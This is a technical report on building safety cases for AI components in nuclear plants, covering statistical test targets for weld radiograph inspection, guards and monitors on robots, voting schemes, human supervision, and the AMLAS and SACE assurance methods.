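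Kalra and Paddock estimated that self-driving cars would have to be driven hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety in terms of deaths and injuries. They concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence before the cars went on public sale.

On a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Bishop of Adelard proposed a more practical measure, counting crashes instead of deaths, since seat belts and airbags would still protect people in a driverless car (Bishop, 2016, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*). He read from RAND's graph that about a million miles would be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. Waymo's later record supports his point, because its fleet provided strong evidence about several types of crash long before it provided enough to draw any conclusion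 about deaths. The method depends on a stable link between minor and serious crashes. A driverless car that rarely had minor crashes but occasionally failed to see a pedestrian while driving at full speed would look safer than it was.

### The target for weld radiographs

The developers of the weld-radiograph system in ONR's sandbox set a target of 90% detection at 95% confidence (90/95), which ONR describes as the current industry standard. The target applies to actionable defects, meaning those that someone has to deal with. Possible defects include pores, wormholes (long gas cavities) and places where the metal has not fused. Under the zero-failure rule, a test needs at least 29 actionable defects to support the target.

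The proposed system has two learned components, one that looks for defects and one that decides whether each defect is actionable or acceptable. An actionable defect can escape if the first component misses it or the second misjudges it. If each component is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the system catches 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of actionable defects. Two components that each only just met a 90/95 target would together catch 81%. The developers can avoid this problem by testing both components together and counting a success only when an actionable defect reaches the radiographer.

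Even 29 defects may be hard to find. ONR notes that defects are scarce because manufacturers work to high standards. If one film in 1,000 showed an actionable defect, the developers would need about 29,000 films to find enough for the smallest test, and more for training. They would also need evidence for each important type of defect. A system that finds 190 of 200 defects meets the 90/95 target, but if 180 of the defects are pores and 20 are fusion defects, it could have found every pore and only half the fusion defects. To support a separate 90/95 claim for each of three defect types, the developers would need at least 87 defects, 29 of each type.

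ONR also reports that the models were "trained and tested on images of each defect type without any 'normal' images". A test like this can measure how many defects the system finds, but not how often it flags a sound weld. A system that flagged every film would get a perfect score. The false-alarm rate is therefore unknown, and so is the amount of work left for the radiographer.

The models may have learned something about sound metal, since a film with one small pore shows mostly sound metal. But nobody can tell from the defect images alone how the system would treat a film with no defect, with its harmless scratches, marks and changes in thickness. This gap is much easier to fill than the shortage of defects, because ordinary films are plentiful. If the developers tested 1,000 normal films and saw 50 false alarms, they could estimate the false-alarm rate at between about 4% and 6.5%. They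 would have to use the same threshold as when they measured detection.

### How much a sample of cleared films can catch

Under the proposal, a radiographer would review only a sample of the films the system cleared. Suppose a plant has 10,000 films, 1% of them show an actionable defect, and the system finds exactly 90% of those. It flags 90 of the 100 defective films and clears the other 10.

If the radiographer reviews a random 5% of the cleared films, each of the ten defects has a 95% chance of being left out. The chance of leaving out all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance of catching at least one is about 40%. The radiographer catches half a defect on average, so nine or ten usually stay in the plant. These figures assume that the radiographer recognises every defect in the sample. At the human detection rate of about 90% that ONR's earlier pilot used, the chance of catching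 at least one falls to 37%.

The radiographer would have to review about 26% of the cleared films for a 95% chance of catching at least one of the ten defective films, and would still miss most of them. A 5% sample is better at revealing that the system has deteriorated badly. If detection fell to 50%, 50 of the cleared films would be defective, and the radiographer would have a 92% chance of catching at least one. The plant would then have a reason to investigate, although the check would miss 47 or 48 of the defects on average. The safety case therefore cannot treat this sample as a second inspection of every weld.

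### When the sums mislead

All these calculations assume that each test resembles a random, independent demand from the system's actual use. If that assumption is wrong, the result can be very misleading even when the arithmetic is correct.

First, the tests must represent the conditions of use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that engineers in 1993 had no method for converting a reliability result from one environment to another. A weld inspection system might find all 29 cracks that technicians made for the test but do worse on cracks that grew in service, which may be finer or lie at an awkward angle. The 95% confidence level accounts for chance in drawing the sample, but not for differences between the test cracks and those found in service.

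Tests can also depend on one another. Thirty films may show only six cracked welds, each radiographed five times, and repeated scans of one crack tend to get the same answer. Statisticians estimate the effective number of independent tests as:

*n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).*

Here *m* is the number of films per weld, and ρ measures how strongly the results for one weld agree, from 0 (no connection) to 1 (always the same). With ρ = 0.5, the 30 films count for about 10 independent tests. Finding every defect in 10 tests supports a detection rate of only 74% at 95% confidence. The same problem arises with 100,000 images of stop signs if a car's camera took many pictures of each sign as the car approached.

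Developers who lack images of real defects can create synthetic ones by simulating radiographs of cracks or copying real cracks into images of sound welds. ONR recommends deciding at the start of a project whether such data, or data from another application, is appropriate. Synthetic data can add variety to the training set, and it can reveal weaknesses if the system fails on a realistic image. But a thousand variations on ten real cracks are not a thousand independent cracks. The system may also respond to traces of the simulation, such as an edge that is slightly too sharp, and score well without learning to recognise real defects.

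A developer can check the simulation by producing synthetic versions of real test welds and comparing the system's answers on the two sets. If the system detects the synthetic cracks more often, the synthetic results are too optimistic. Close agreement would justify more trust in the simulation, but only for the kinds of crack compared. It would be sensible for a safety claim to report synthetic and real results separately, so that a large synthetic test does not obscure the results of a small real one.

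Repeated use of one test set causes a different error. Suppose developers test 20 versions of a model, each with a true detection rate of 90%, and use 29 fresh defects for each version. The chance that at least one version finds all 29 is about 62%, although the chance for any one version is less than 5%. If the developers then present only the successful version, the assessor will be far too confident in it. When all the versions face the same 29 defects, their results are linked and the 62% figure changes, but choosing the best score still favours lucky versions. The usual protection is to have someone else hold the final test set and to use it only once. The supplier should also disclose how many versions it tried.

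### Weighting test results by expected use

When a test set contains the wrong mix of cases, testers can sometimes correct for it. They weight the error rate for each kind of case by how often that kind occurs in use, as with the landing camera in clear and foggy weather.

Dong and colleagues developed a much more detailed version of this calculation. They divide all possible inputs into small cells and estimate two numbers for each: the probability *Opᵢ* that an input in use falls into cell *i*, and the probability λᵢ that the model misclassifies an input from that cell. The overall probability of misclassification is then the weighted sum:

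*λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ.*

The researchers find the first number by fitting a smooth curve to data that they assume is typical of actual use. They find the second by trying many small variations of the inputs in each cell and counting the wrong answers. Each cell must be small enough that all its inputs have the same right answer, so they make it smaller than the shortest distance between known examples with different labels. If a cell still contains examples with two different labels, they assume that the model always fails there.

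They first tried the method on points in a square, where each point belonged to one of two categories. This kept the problem small enough to examine every cell, 62,500 of them in the main example:

| Data set | Errors on an ordinary test | Estimated failures, all cells weighted equally | Estimated failures, weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
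| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the main example, weighting by use raised the estimated failure rate by nearly two-thirds. The model made most of its mistakes near the boundary between the two categories, where many of the inputs also fell. The weighting made little difference for the sparse data because the inputs were spread more evenly.

All the weighted estimates are lower than the error rates on the ordinary tests. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the models' resistance to small changes in these simple examples. The estimates may also be low because the method treats the model's most common answer as correct in cells that contain no labelled example. If the model is consistently wrong throughout such a cell, the method records no failures there. The gap between the test error and the weighted estimate is widest for the sparse data and narrowest for the dense data, as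 one would expect if the method were missing errors in these cells. An assessor would want experts to label a sample of them before accepting the lower figure.

Images have too many possible cells to test them all, so Dong and colleagues used a second network to compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers, estimated expected use from the compressed images, and tested a random selection of cells. For handwritten digits, the weighted failure rate was much lower than the unweighted one. For the small photographs in CIFAR-10, the two rates were closer because the estimated pattern of use was more even.

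They also applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle and to a wheeled robot that recognised five traffic signs. Training the robot's model to resist small changes in its images lowered a standard measure of its accuracy from 0.98 to about 0.81, a drop that testing resistance alone would not have shown. The researchers concluded that such training can make a model less reliable in use if it lowers accuracy too much.

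The largest uncertainty is often the pattern of use. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that developers commonly collect training data with similar numbers of each category, regardless of how often the categories occur in service. The weld developers' images, all of which show defects, are an extreme case. A duty holder could improve the estimate by collecting ordinary films from the plant and recording which pipe thicknesses and exposures are common, without labelling the films for defects. But very few of those films would show an actionable defect, so the estimated miss rate would still depend on a small number of real examples.

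## Designing the system so that less depends on the AI

If a duty holder cannot show that a learned component is reliable enough, it can try to show that the plant stays safe when the component fails. Participants in the pilot sandbox recommended assuming failure wherever the consequences could be serious. Engineers then ask what would prevent a leak after the weld inspection system has missed a crack, rather than how often it misses one.

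Engineers first analyse the hazards, including those specific to AI. They then identify a safe state, a condition in which the equipment can remain without causing harm. Next, they add guards and monitors that work independently of the AI and can bring the equipment to that state. Finally, they claim a reliability figure only for the parts they can test, usually the guards.

### Three ways to justify a component that will sometimes fail

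Adelard sets out three claims that a duty holder could make about a failure of the AI:

- The rest of the system can tolerate the failure, so it causes no hazard.
- The failure could cause a hazard, but other equipment or people would prevent the harm.
- The failure could cause harm, but the AI prevents greater harm elsewhere and the remaining risk is ALARP.

A real system will often need a different claim for each hazard. A waste-sorting robot, for example, might be too weak to damage its enclosure but still need a detector to catch its sorting errors. The duty holder might accept the remaining risk because the robot keeps workers away from radiation.

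Tolerance is the strongest of these claims, because it holds even if nobody notices that the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI system adjusts the flow of water through a pipe, and mechanical stops keep the valve between two positions. If every flow between them is safe, a bad choice may waste energy but harms nobody. Safety becomes harder to show as the AI controls more settings. Five settings with ten values each give 100,000 combinations, and the engineers must show that all of them are safe.

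Safe limits alone don't justify using the AI. Adelard points out that a random number generator behind the same limits would be just as safe. The duty holder must also show that the AI does the job better than a conventional controller would. The evidence for this can be weaker than the evidence for safety, since a mistake would only reduce performance.

An AI system with no safety role can still affect safety indirectly. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian, UK and US regulators give the example of a system that recommends less maintenance on a turbine. The turbine, and the reactor with it, might then shut down unexpectedly more often. If the reactor's protection system fails once in 10,000 demands, a rise from one demand a year to three would triple the expected rate of failures, even with no change to the protection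 system.

### Hazard analysis when nobody can list the faults

Engineers usually analyse hazards by listing the ways each component can fail and tracing the consequences. They cannot list every way a learned component can fail, so Adelard recommends looking at the system from several perspectives.

The analysts first decide what to include in the system. For the weld system, this might include the radiographer and the supplier of the training data. They then model the equipment, the flow of data, people's tasks and the supply chain separately. They go through each model with guidewords, which are short prompts that engineers use in conventional hazard studies. "Less" might lead them to consider a missed crack, "more" so many flagged films that the radiographer starts to rush, and "other" a correct result attached to the wrong weld. Finally, they decide which risks to accept and what would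 make them repeat the analysis.

Adelard calls the unwanted behaviours of AI "pathologies" and separates them from their causes and symptoms. If a weld model has learned to respond to one scanner's image noise, that is the pathology. The cause would be one-sided training data, and the symptom might be a sudden change in how many films the model flags when the plant buys a new scanner. Some pathologies have no visible symptom, as when the model passes a cracked weld. Mulvana (2024), describing a safety case for a robotic glovebox, lists causes including unrepresentative training, tampered data and badly specified goals. Adelard wants researchers to compile a standard set of AI guidewords. Until they do, each team of analysts has to write much of its own.

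ONR and the Environment Agency concluded that each mode of use needs a separate analysis. A glovebox robot under remote control can injure the operator by pushing back too hard through the controls. Autonomous operation removes that hazard, but then no operator is guiding the arm away from the glovebox wall.

Adelard accepts that the opacity of a trained model undermines any claim to have found every hazard. Engineers can partly avoid this problem by starting from what the equipment can physically do, as participants in the pilot did with the glovebox wall.

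### Grading by autonomy, consequence and detectability

The amount of protection should depend on the risk. In its route map, Adelard grades AI systems partly by what they may do without a person:

| Autonomy | Example | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Retrieves documents for an operator | Low |
| Advice | Highlights a person on a security camera | Low |
| Limited control | Adjusts a single valve within set limits | Medium |
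| Full autonomy | Plans and drives its own route around a site | High |

These grades are only relative, and a system that gives information could still be very dangerous if it misled operators during a critical task. Adelard therefore also uses the grid set out earlier, which grades systems by the consequence of a failure and whether anyone would notice it.

Adelard calls a failure detectable if a conventional monitor or a person would probably notice it at once or soon afterwards, and undetectable if finding it would take a detailed investigation or if the wrong answer looks just like a right one. An undetectable failure may persist until it begins to harm other equipment in the plant.

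The weld system shows why a duty holder needs both gradings. If the system only advises a radiographer, its autonomy is low. But a wrongly cleared crack is hard to detect, and in a pipe that matters to reactor safety, the grade for consequence and detectability would be high. Designing for the higher grade would be prudent.

### A simple guard on a storage-pond robot

*Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) works through the design of a guard for a hypothetical robot that surveys a pond where spent nuclear fuel lies under more than 10 metres of water. The robot relies on learned components to navigate, and the paper focuses on the danger that it might hit the pond's structure or contents.

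The guard is a ring of flexible whiskers around the robot. When a whisker touches something, it presses a switch that cuts the power to the propellers. Engineers can predict how switches and relays fail, so they can justify a reliability figure for the guard. They need to show only that the AI doesn't bump the robot into things so often that the switches wear out or an annoyed operator disables them.

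The guard must also act in time, because a robot without power keeps drifting. Suppose the robot moves at 0.2 metres a second, the relays take a tenth of a second to open, and the water then slows the robot by 0.1 metres a second every second. It travels about 22 centimetres after the whisker touches the wall. At twice the speed, it travels 84 centimetres. Whiskers 30 centimetres long would work only at the lower speed. The safety case would therefore also need a speed limit that the AI cannot override, such as one imposed by a less powerful motor.

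Stopping can also create a hazard, because nobody may be able to retrieve the robot. Anderson and Dennis list this among the other hazards, and a duty holder might deal with it by attaching a rope to the robot.

Anderson and Dennis were "reasonably certain" that engineers could use the whisker design now. Their safety case contains placeholders for documents that a real project would have to supply, so it shows how such an argument can be structured but doesn't prove that a particular robot is safe.

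### What monitors can watch

A guard like the whiskers reacts to one physical event. Adelard describes three broader types of monitor:

| Monitor | What it measures | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | The AI's surroundings and inputs | A light meter that stops a camera-guided robot in the dark | Some operating limits are hard to measure |
| Health | The AI's internal state | An alarm when the model's confidence score drops | The signal comes from the component that may be wrong |
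| Behaviour | The AI's outputs and their effects | An interlock that blocks an unsafe valve position | It misses wrong answers that stay within the limits |

To set the limits, engineers need to know where the system is safe and where it works well, which Adelard calls the safe region and the effective region. Normal operation should stay inside both. For a glovebox arm, the safe region might be every position from which it cannot strike the wall. The effective region might be the positions and lighting in which tests showed that it picks up objects correctly. If the lights dim, the arm may leave the effective region but remain safe, and the operator can wait for it to recover. If it approaches the wall, the guard must intervene. The effective region is harder to define, because a learned component can fail unexpectedly well inside it.

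Engineers can sometimes reduce what they have to monitor by changing the surroundings. For example, a program that judges whether an image is bright enough may be hard to write and test, but engineers can install more lamps and a light meter instead.

A behaviour monitor works best when engineers can check an answer more easily than they can produce it. For example, an AI system might propose a sequence of movements for a robotic arm, and a conventional simulator could test it before the arm moves. Even a very unreliable AI can then be useful. If it proposes 100 ways to lay out a component and 99 fail the check, the engineers still have one good design. The check must be trustworthy, and there must be time to run it. The Canadian, UK and US regulators use this point to distinguish AI that helps to design or maintain safety systems from AI that controls them in real time, where the plant may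 have to respond before anyone can verify the output.

### Switching to a simpler controller

Stopping the equipment whenever the AI goes wrong can be expensive or even dangerous. Engineers can instead add a simpler controller and a switch that selects between it and the AI while the system runs. The AI keeps control as long as a monitor predicts that its next action will keep the system in the safe region. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over and returns the system to a safe condition. The switch has to act while the simple controller can still do this. The duty holder must then substantiate the monitor, the switch and the simple controller, but not the AI.

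Anderson and Dennis's second design for the pond robot uses part of this idea. An image classifier and a separate ultrasound or laser sensor both detect obstacles, and a controller that follows written rules then steers the robot away. Unlike the weights of a neural network, these rules suit model checking, in which a program checks every state that the rules allow against a safety requirement. If the robot takes too long to avoid an obstacle, a timer stops it.

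This design would keep more of the benefits of autonomy than the whiskers do, because the robot could go round an obstacle and carry on. But Anderson and Dennis did not yet consider it feasible. The software that could verify the rules was an academic tool built on Java, and they would have preferred a programming language and operating system suited to safety-critical work.

Many uses of AI have no simpler controller to switch to, since engineers would not have chosen AI if a conventional program could do the job. Adelard therefore expects most handovers to be to a person. For the weld system, the fallback might be for radiographers to read every film, as they did before the plant had AI. The plant would need to keep enough trained radiographers to do this.

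### Several models and a vote

Another design uses several models and combines their answers. The result depends on the voting rule and on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose that each weld model misses 10% of defects and wrongly flags 5% of sound welds:

| Voting rule | Defects missed, independent errors | Defects missed, half of each model's misses shared by all | False alarms, independent errors |
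|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Two models, either can flag | 1% | 5.3% | 9.8% |
| Two models, both must flag | 19% | 14.7% | 0.3% |
| Three models, majority decides | 2.8% | 5.8% | 0.7% |

If either model can flag a weld, the plant misses fewer defects but gets almost twice as many false alarms. Engineers call this a one-out-of-two vote, and the pond robot uses one for its two obstacle sensors. If both models must flag the weld, the plant misses more defects than it would with one model.

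Shared errors remove much of the benefit. In the third column, half of each model's misses are defects that every model misses, perhaps because the experts who labelled the training scans overlooked similar ones. Two models then miss 5.3% of defects instead of 1%, and adding more models cannot bring the figure below 5%.

A duty holder who wants credit for voting therefore needs to test how often the models fail together. Different kinds of equipment are more likely to fail on different cases. The pond robot's camera needs light, for example, but its ultrasonic sensor doesn't. Adelard also suggests pairing a powerful model with a simpler one, such as a decision tree, that can veto unsafe outputs. Assessors can read the simpler model's rules, but it will catch only the mistakes those rules cover.

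### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A learned component is least trustworthy on inputs unlike its training data. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to recognise such inputs, so that the system can request help instead of relying on the component's output. Some methods compare the model's internal values or output scores with those it produced for familiar inputs. Others change the model to make unfamiliar inputs easier to recognise.

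In March 2026 Adelard concluded that duty holders should not rely heavily on methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs. All of these methods assume that the training data has the same pattern as the data in service, which is often in doubt. Better detection can also make the model's ordinary answers less accurate. Adelard gives no detection rates, so its conclusion is a judgement about the state of research. It advises developers to make the model more robust, and analysts to examine what would happen if an unfamiliar input went undetected.

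These detectors are also hard to test, because the testers must choose the unfamiliar inputs in advance. A detector that rejects a photograph of a cat might still accept a radiograph of an unfamiliar alloy, which looks much more like the training images.

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 20 of a plant's 10,000 films are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of the familiar ones. It flags 19 unfamiliar films and 499 familiar ones, so about 96% of its warnings are false.

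A conventional measurement is often better than a learned detector. If the weld system's limits cover pipes 10 to 30 millimetres thick, a thickness gauge can enforce them without a second learned component. For differences that nobody can measure, the duty holder can assume that the component fails every time it is outside its limits, as Kläs and colleagues did for stop signs. The duty holder then needs evidence of how often the component is outside its limits, but not of how well a detector works.

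### A gamma detector for sorted waste

The waste-sorting proposal in ONR's 2025–26 sandbox shows how a guard can catch one type of error and miss another. To speed up sorting, the AI would identify certain items by sight, and a gamma detector would check their radioactivity. According to ONR, the AI's "detection performance is approximately 80%".

Suppose that a batch contains 1,000 items, of which 100 are the ones the plant wants to pick out. If 80% means that the AI finds 80 of these 100, it misses 20. Suppose that it also wrongly picks out 45 of the other 900, and that the gamma detector recognises 99% of the target items and never mistakes another item for one. The arrangement of the check then makes a large difference:

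| Arrangement | Items measured | Target items missed, on average | Wrong items picked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | 20 | 45 |
| Detector checks only the items the AI picks out | 125 | 20.8 | 0 |
| Detector checks every item and makes the final decision | 1,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Detector checks every item, and either it or the AI can pick one out | 1,000 | 0.2 | 45 |

Using the detector to check only the items the AI picks out removes all of the AI's false identifications. But the detector occasionally rejects an item the AI correctly found, and it never checks the 20 items the AI missed, so even a perfect detector would leave those 20 behind.

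ONR describes the system as part of "defence in depth", in which several independent protections would have to fail before anyone came to harm. But an item can be missed if the AI alone fails, unless the plant has another check further along.

If the detector checks every item and makes the final decision, the plant can assume that the AI always fails and still find 99 of the 100 items. But the AI then contributes nothing to the safety claim, and much of the gain in speed may disappear. At 30 seconds an item, measuring 125 items takes about an hour, while measuring all 1,000 takes more than eight hours. The figure of 0.2 in the last row of the table, which looks best for safety, assumes that the AI and the detector fail independently. A piece of metal lying on top of a target item could hide it from the camera and block its radiation, so the plant might have to spread the items out first.

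In the published summary, ONR does not define detection performance. If 80% is the share of the AI's identifications that are correct, the AI could have missed almost any number of items. ONR also does not say whether the detector measures the items that the AI leaves behind.

The third question is whether the AI would pick out the more or the less radioactive items. The project concerns separating intermediate-level waste from low-level or non-radioactive waste. If the AI picks out intermediate-level items, any it misses could go to a disposal route that is not strict enough. If it picks out low-level items, any it misses stay with the more radioactive waste, which costs money but is much less dangerous. In that case, the detector needs to check only the items the AI picks out.

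### A person as the safeguard

Many proposals rely on a person to catch the AI's mistakes. Adelard says this works only if the person can recognise when to intervene and can bring the system to a safe state in time. It distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves every decision or only the most important ones, from a human "on the loop", who watches and can step in. It considers a human in the loop the most realistic arrangement for nuclear uses.

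Human supervision cannot prevent an accident if the operator has too little time to act. Suppose the pond robot is one metre from a wall and moving towards it at 0.2 metres a second. If the operator takes two seconds to notice, one and a half to decide and one to press the stop button, the robot will be 10 centimetres from the wall and need about 20 centimetres to stop, so even an attentive operator would be too late. A radiographer, by contrast, may have hours to re-examine a film.

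People also stop paying attention. The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg had a safety driver at the wheel, and American investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone. A reliable AI can make this worse. If it makes one mistake in 1,000 films, a radiographer who checks 100 films a day will see a mistake about once every two working weeks.

Adelard describes several other causes of over-reliance. Operators may trust the AI on difficult cases because it did well on easy ones, or assume it has considered information it never received. A company may also use AI so that it can employ less experienced staff, who are less able to spot the AI's mistakes. Operators can also trust the AI too little, like the radiographer who starts to dismiss flags because most are false alarms.

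Adelard recommends keeping logs that let operators investigate an answer, marking information that comes from AI, and providing a way to return to a trusted earlier state. It also thinks operators need to be able to do the task themselves. It warns against adding a person mainly to take the blame for mistakes that the system gives them no practical way to detect or correct.

The duty holder could also reverse the roles, so that a radiographer reads each film first and the AI raises an alert if its result differs. If each missed 10% of defects independently, only 1% would be missed by both. The real figure would probably be higher, because some cracks are hard for both to detect and the radiographer may wrongly overrule the AI. If the AI failed completely, the plant would still have the radiographer's reading. But this arrangement saves little work, and Adelard warns that radiographers may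 gradually lose their skill if they come to expect the AI to catch their mistakes.

Testers could insert known AI mistakes into the supervising radiographer's normal work and count how many the radiographer catches. Under the zero-failure rule, showing with 95% confidence that the radiographer catches at least 90% of mistakes requires at least 29 inserted mistakes, all of them caught. The test should be spread over weeks of ordinary work, because a radiographer who expects 29 mistakes in an afternoon will look much harder than one who expects a mistake every fortnight.

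### When guards remove the benefit of the AI

A strict guard is easier to substantiate but lets the AI do less. The pond robot's whiskers, for example, stop it whenever they touch something, even if a small turn would have avoided the obstacle. A duty holder could go further and allow an AI system to act only on inputs someone has already tested. The system would then be very predictable, but the plant would lose the main advantage of machine learning, its ability to handle cases nobody has listed.

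Some wrong answers also pass every simple check. In the sludge proposal from ONR's sandbox, a monitor can reject a physically impossible estimate of how runny the sludge is, but not an estimate that is normal for sludge and wrong for this batch.

The plant could fit a conventional level switch that stops the filling at a height that is safe for every type of sludge. The operator could then ignore the AI without creating a hazard. But the containers would hold no more than if nobody had measured the sludge, and the project would lose much of the saving that justifies it. According to ONR, Sellafield has put the full saving at £100 million to £500 million. To fill the containers higher, the plant would need either strong evidence that the AI's estimates are right or an independent way to measure the sludge.

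## Building a safety case and looking for its faults

A duty holder with test results, guards and trained operators still has to argue, in a safety case, that together these make the plant safe enough. The writers of the case know which conclusion they want, so they need a way to look for reasons it might be wrong.

### Three claims in order

The mock case from ONR's pilot sandbox replaces the broad claim that a system is acceptably safe with one that people can check, that it meets its requirements. As the diagram published by ONR and the Environment Agency shows, the replacement works only if meeting the requirements would really make the system acceptable. The duty holder therefore has three things to show, and for the weld system they might look like this:

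| Claim | Evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements are adequate | Hazard analysis, calculations of how fast cracks grow, review by radiographers and structural engineers | Nobody can prove that the list of hazards is complete |
| The system meets them now | Tests of the final version on fresh defects, tests of the guards and of the people who use the system | Serious defects are scarce, and the results may not hold for untested films |
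| It will go on meeting them | Limits on scanners and weld types, control over changes, monitoring, a plan for withdrawing the system | The conditions that matter have not happened yet |

To show that a 90% detection rate is adequate, the licensee has to work backwards from the accident. Suppose a crack in a pipe takes six years to grow from barely visible to dangerous, and the plant inspects the pipe every two years. The system then gets about three chances to find the crack. If its misses were independent, it would miss the crack all three times in only 1 of 1,000 cases. But a model that misses a crack once may well miss it again, even after the crack has grown. If the structural engineers assumed independent misses, the 90% requirement would be too weak, and a system could meet it without making the pipe safe.

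The licensee should also explain why it wants to use AI at all. Anderson and Dennis put a study of the alternatives near the top of their case for the pond robot, alongside the hazard analysis and the safety requirements. Their robot was hypothetical, so they could assume the study had already found an autonomous robot necessary, but a real licensee would have to carry out the study.

For the second claim, the sandbox participants thought assessors should judge the whole system by whether its outputs meet the requirements. Much of the evidence then has little to do with AI. For the glovebox, the evidence they listed included the strength of the enclosure and how operators would respond to alarms.

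The third claim is the hardest to support because the licensee needs the evidence before the system enters service, when it has no service record. Some participants wanted to argue that the AI would start from a known level of performance and improve with experience. A licensee cannot use that argument if it freezes the model, as the group recommended, and it still has to allow for changes in the model's surroundings.

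In practice, a licensee can make only a conditional version of this claim. It can argue that the system will meet its requirements as long as certain conditions hold, and that someone will notice and act if they stop holding. It then needs evidence about the monitors and the people who must respond to them.

### AMLAS: building the case for a learned component

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), describes a six-stage method for assembling the evidence about a learned component. At the end of each stage, the developers complete a template argument with their own claims and evidence. The templates use Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing a safety argument as a diagram.

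In the first stage, scoping, the developers use the hazards of the whole system to decide which safety requirements the learned component must meet. These requirements are not yet specific to machine learning. In York's main example, when a car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing and locate them correctly. If a person or another device provides a backup, the component's requirement can be less demanding, but the developers must allow for people's tendency to trust automation too much.

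In the second stage, they turn these requirements into measurable targets. For the car, the model's box around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger than the smallest box that would fit, and the model must detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93. It must also work across the expected range of lighting and for people in any pose. Experts then review these targets, or simulate a car that meets them, to check the mock case's first claim for this one component: whether meeting the targets would make the car safe.

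The third stage is data management. The developers specify what makes the data relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, then collect three sets: one for building the model, one for their own tests and one for independent verification. The data can rarely be complete. For example, a system that recognises 43 types of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction faces 16,856 combinations. York's researchers accept gaps, but the developers must identify them and explain why the gaps do no harm.

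Accurate labels can matter as much as the number of examples. The guidance cites a study of eye scans in which the same model made 30% fewer errors after three specialists switched from labelling by majority vote to resolving their disagreements by adjudication. The weld developers would have good reason to do the same when their radiographers disagree about a film.

In the fourth stage, model learning, the developers train and test several candidate models and choose one. They log each important decision, for example why they chose a neural network or where they set the threshold for reporting a defect. If five models all meet the minimum requirement but each is best at detecting a different type of defect, the developers should explain in the log why they chose the one they did.

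A separate team carries out the fifth stage, verification, with data the developers have never seen. The team tries to break the model with realistic but difficult cases, such as a faint crack near the edge of a badly exposed film, and keeps these cases secret from the developers. It must check every safety requirement by testing, formal proof or both, and report the results in terms a safety engineer can use.

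In the last stage, deployment, the developers install the model in the real system, test it in realistic scenarios, and list the errors they expect and how the system should respond to them. In one of York's examples, a model detects a pedestrian in only 80% of camera frames, so the car relies on the majority result from several frames. If errors in different frames were independent, using five frames would raise detection to about 94%. But consecutive frames look much alike, so the model may miss a pedestrian in dark clothing in all five. The developers would therefore need to test whole sequences of frames.

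Following AMLAS produces a lot of documentation. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which presents a safety case for the pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence in the AMLAS process. The method is most useful for showing which evidence is missing. It helps much less in deciding how much evidence is enough, because developers must show at nearly every stage that something is "sufficient" and mostly have to set that standard themselves.

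The guidance also assumes that the hazard analysis of the whole system is correct, and leaves most of the argument about continued safety in service to other documents. It therefore supports the mock case's second claim much better than the third.

It is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. York has since begun adapting it to models that learn by trial and error. *Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning* (Imrie and Stefanakos, 2025) describes a robot arm in a mock glovebox, with two 3D cameras and 3D-printed "fuel pellets". The arm needs so much practice that it trains in a simulator, so the developers also need evidence that the simulator's physics is accurate and that the simulated glovebox resembles the real one. The safety analysis assumes that someone has disentangled the objects before the arm handles them. In a real plant, the safety case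 would have to show who does this and what happens if they forget.

### SACE and the robotic glovebox

York's researchers developed a companion method for the whole system, called Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE). Engineers who follow its eight stages do the following:

1. Describe where and how the system will operate.
2. Identify decisions that could lead to harm.
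3. Write rules for safe operation.
4. Turn those rules into detailed safety requirements.
5. Show that the design meets the requirements.
6. Deal with hazardous failures.
7. Plan for operation outside the intended conditions.
8. Verify the finished system.

They repeat earlier stages when later work reveals a problem. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes SACE as a method for complex but known settings, and borrows from it to examine railway systems that are still concepts.

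In *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics*, Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues (2024) describe how engineers applied SACE to a nuclear glovebox. The engineers took a real glovebox with two robot arms, built for processing samples of low radioactivity, and imagined adding AI that would identify a sample and then cut, clean and package it.

The second step was the most distinctive. For each decision the robot would make, the engineers compared the true situation with how the robot might interpret it, because a hazard can arise wherever the two differ. In one scenario, an arm carrying an object continues along its path even though its own mounting frame is in the way. The collision could damage the frame and breach the containment. The engineers therefore required a moving arm to keep a safe distance from the frame. The vision system would have to meet part of this requirement, and its developers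 could use AMLAS to show that it detects the frame reliably.

In another scenario, the arm picks up a radioactive object with the wrong tool attached, which could spread contamination inside the glovebox. The arm must therefore have the correct tool attached before it grasps anything. A conventional switch or tag reader might be able to confirm this, so the requirement doesn't have to depend on a learned component.

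The work was much larger than the team had expected. Even a single glovebox involved so many tasks that the engineers limited the study to four: moving to a destination, grasping an object, preparing to cut a sample and classifying objects. They estimated that the project was about 40% complete, with only the first two stages finished. They expected a safety case for the AI to take at least as much effort as the conventional one, which would roughly double the time spent on safety assurance in the short term.

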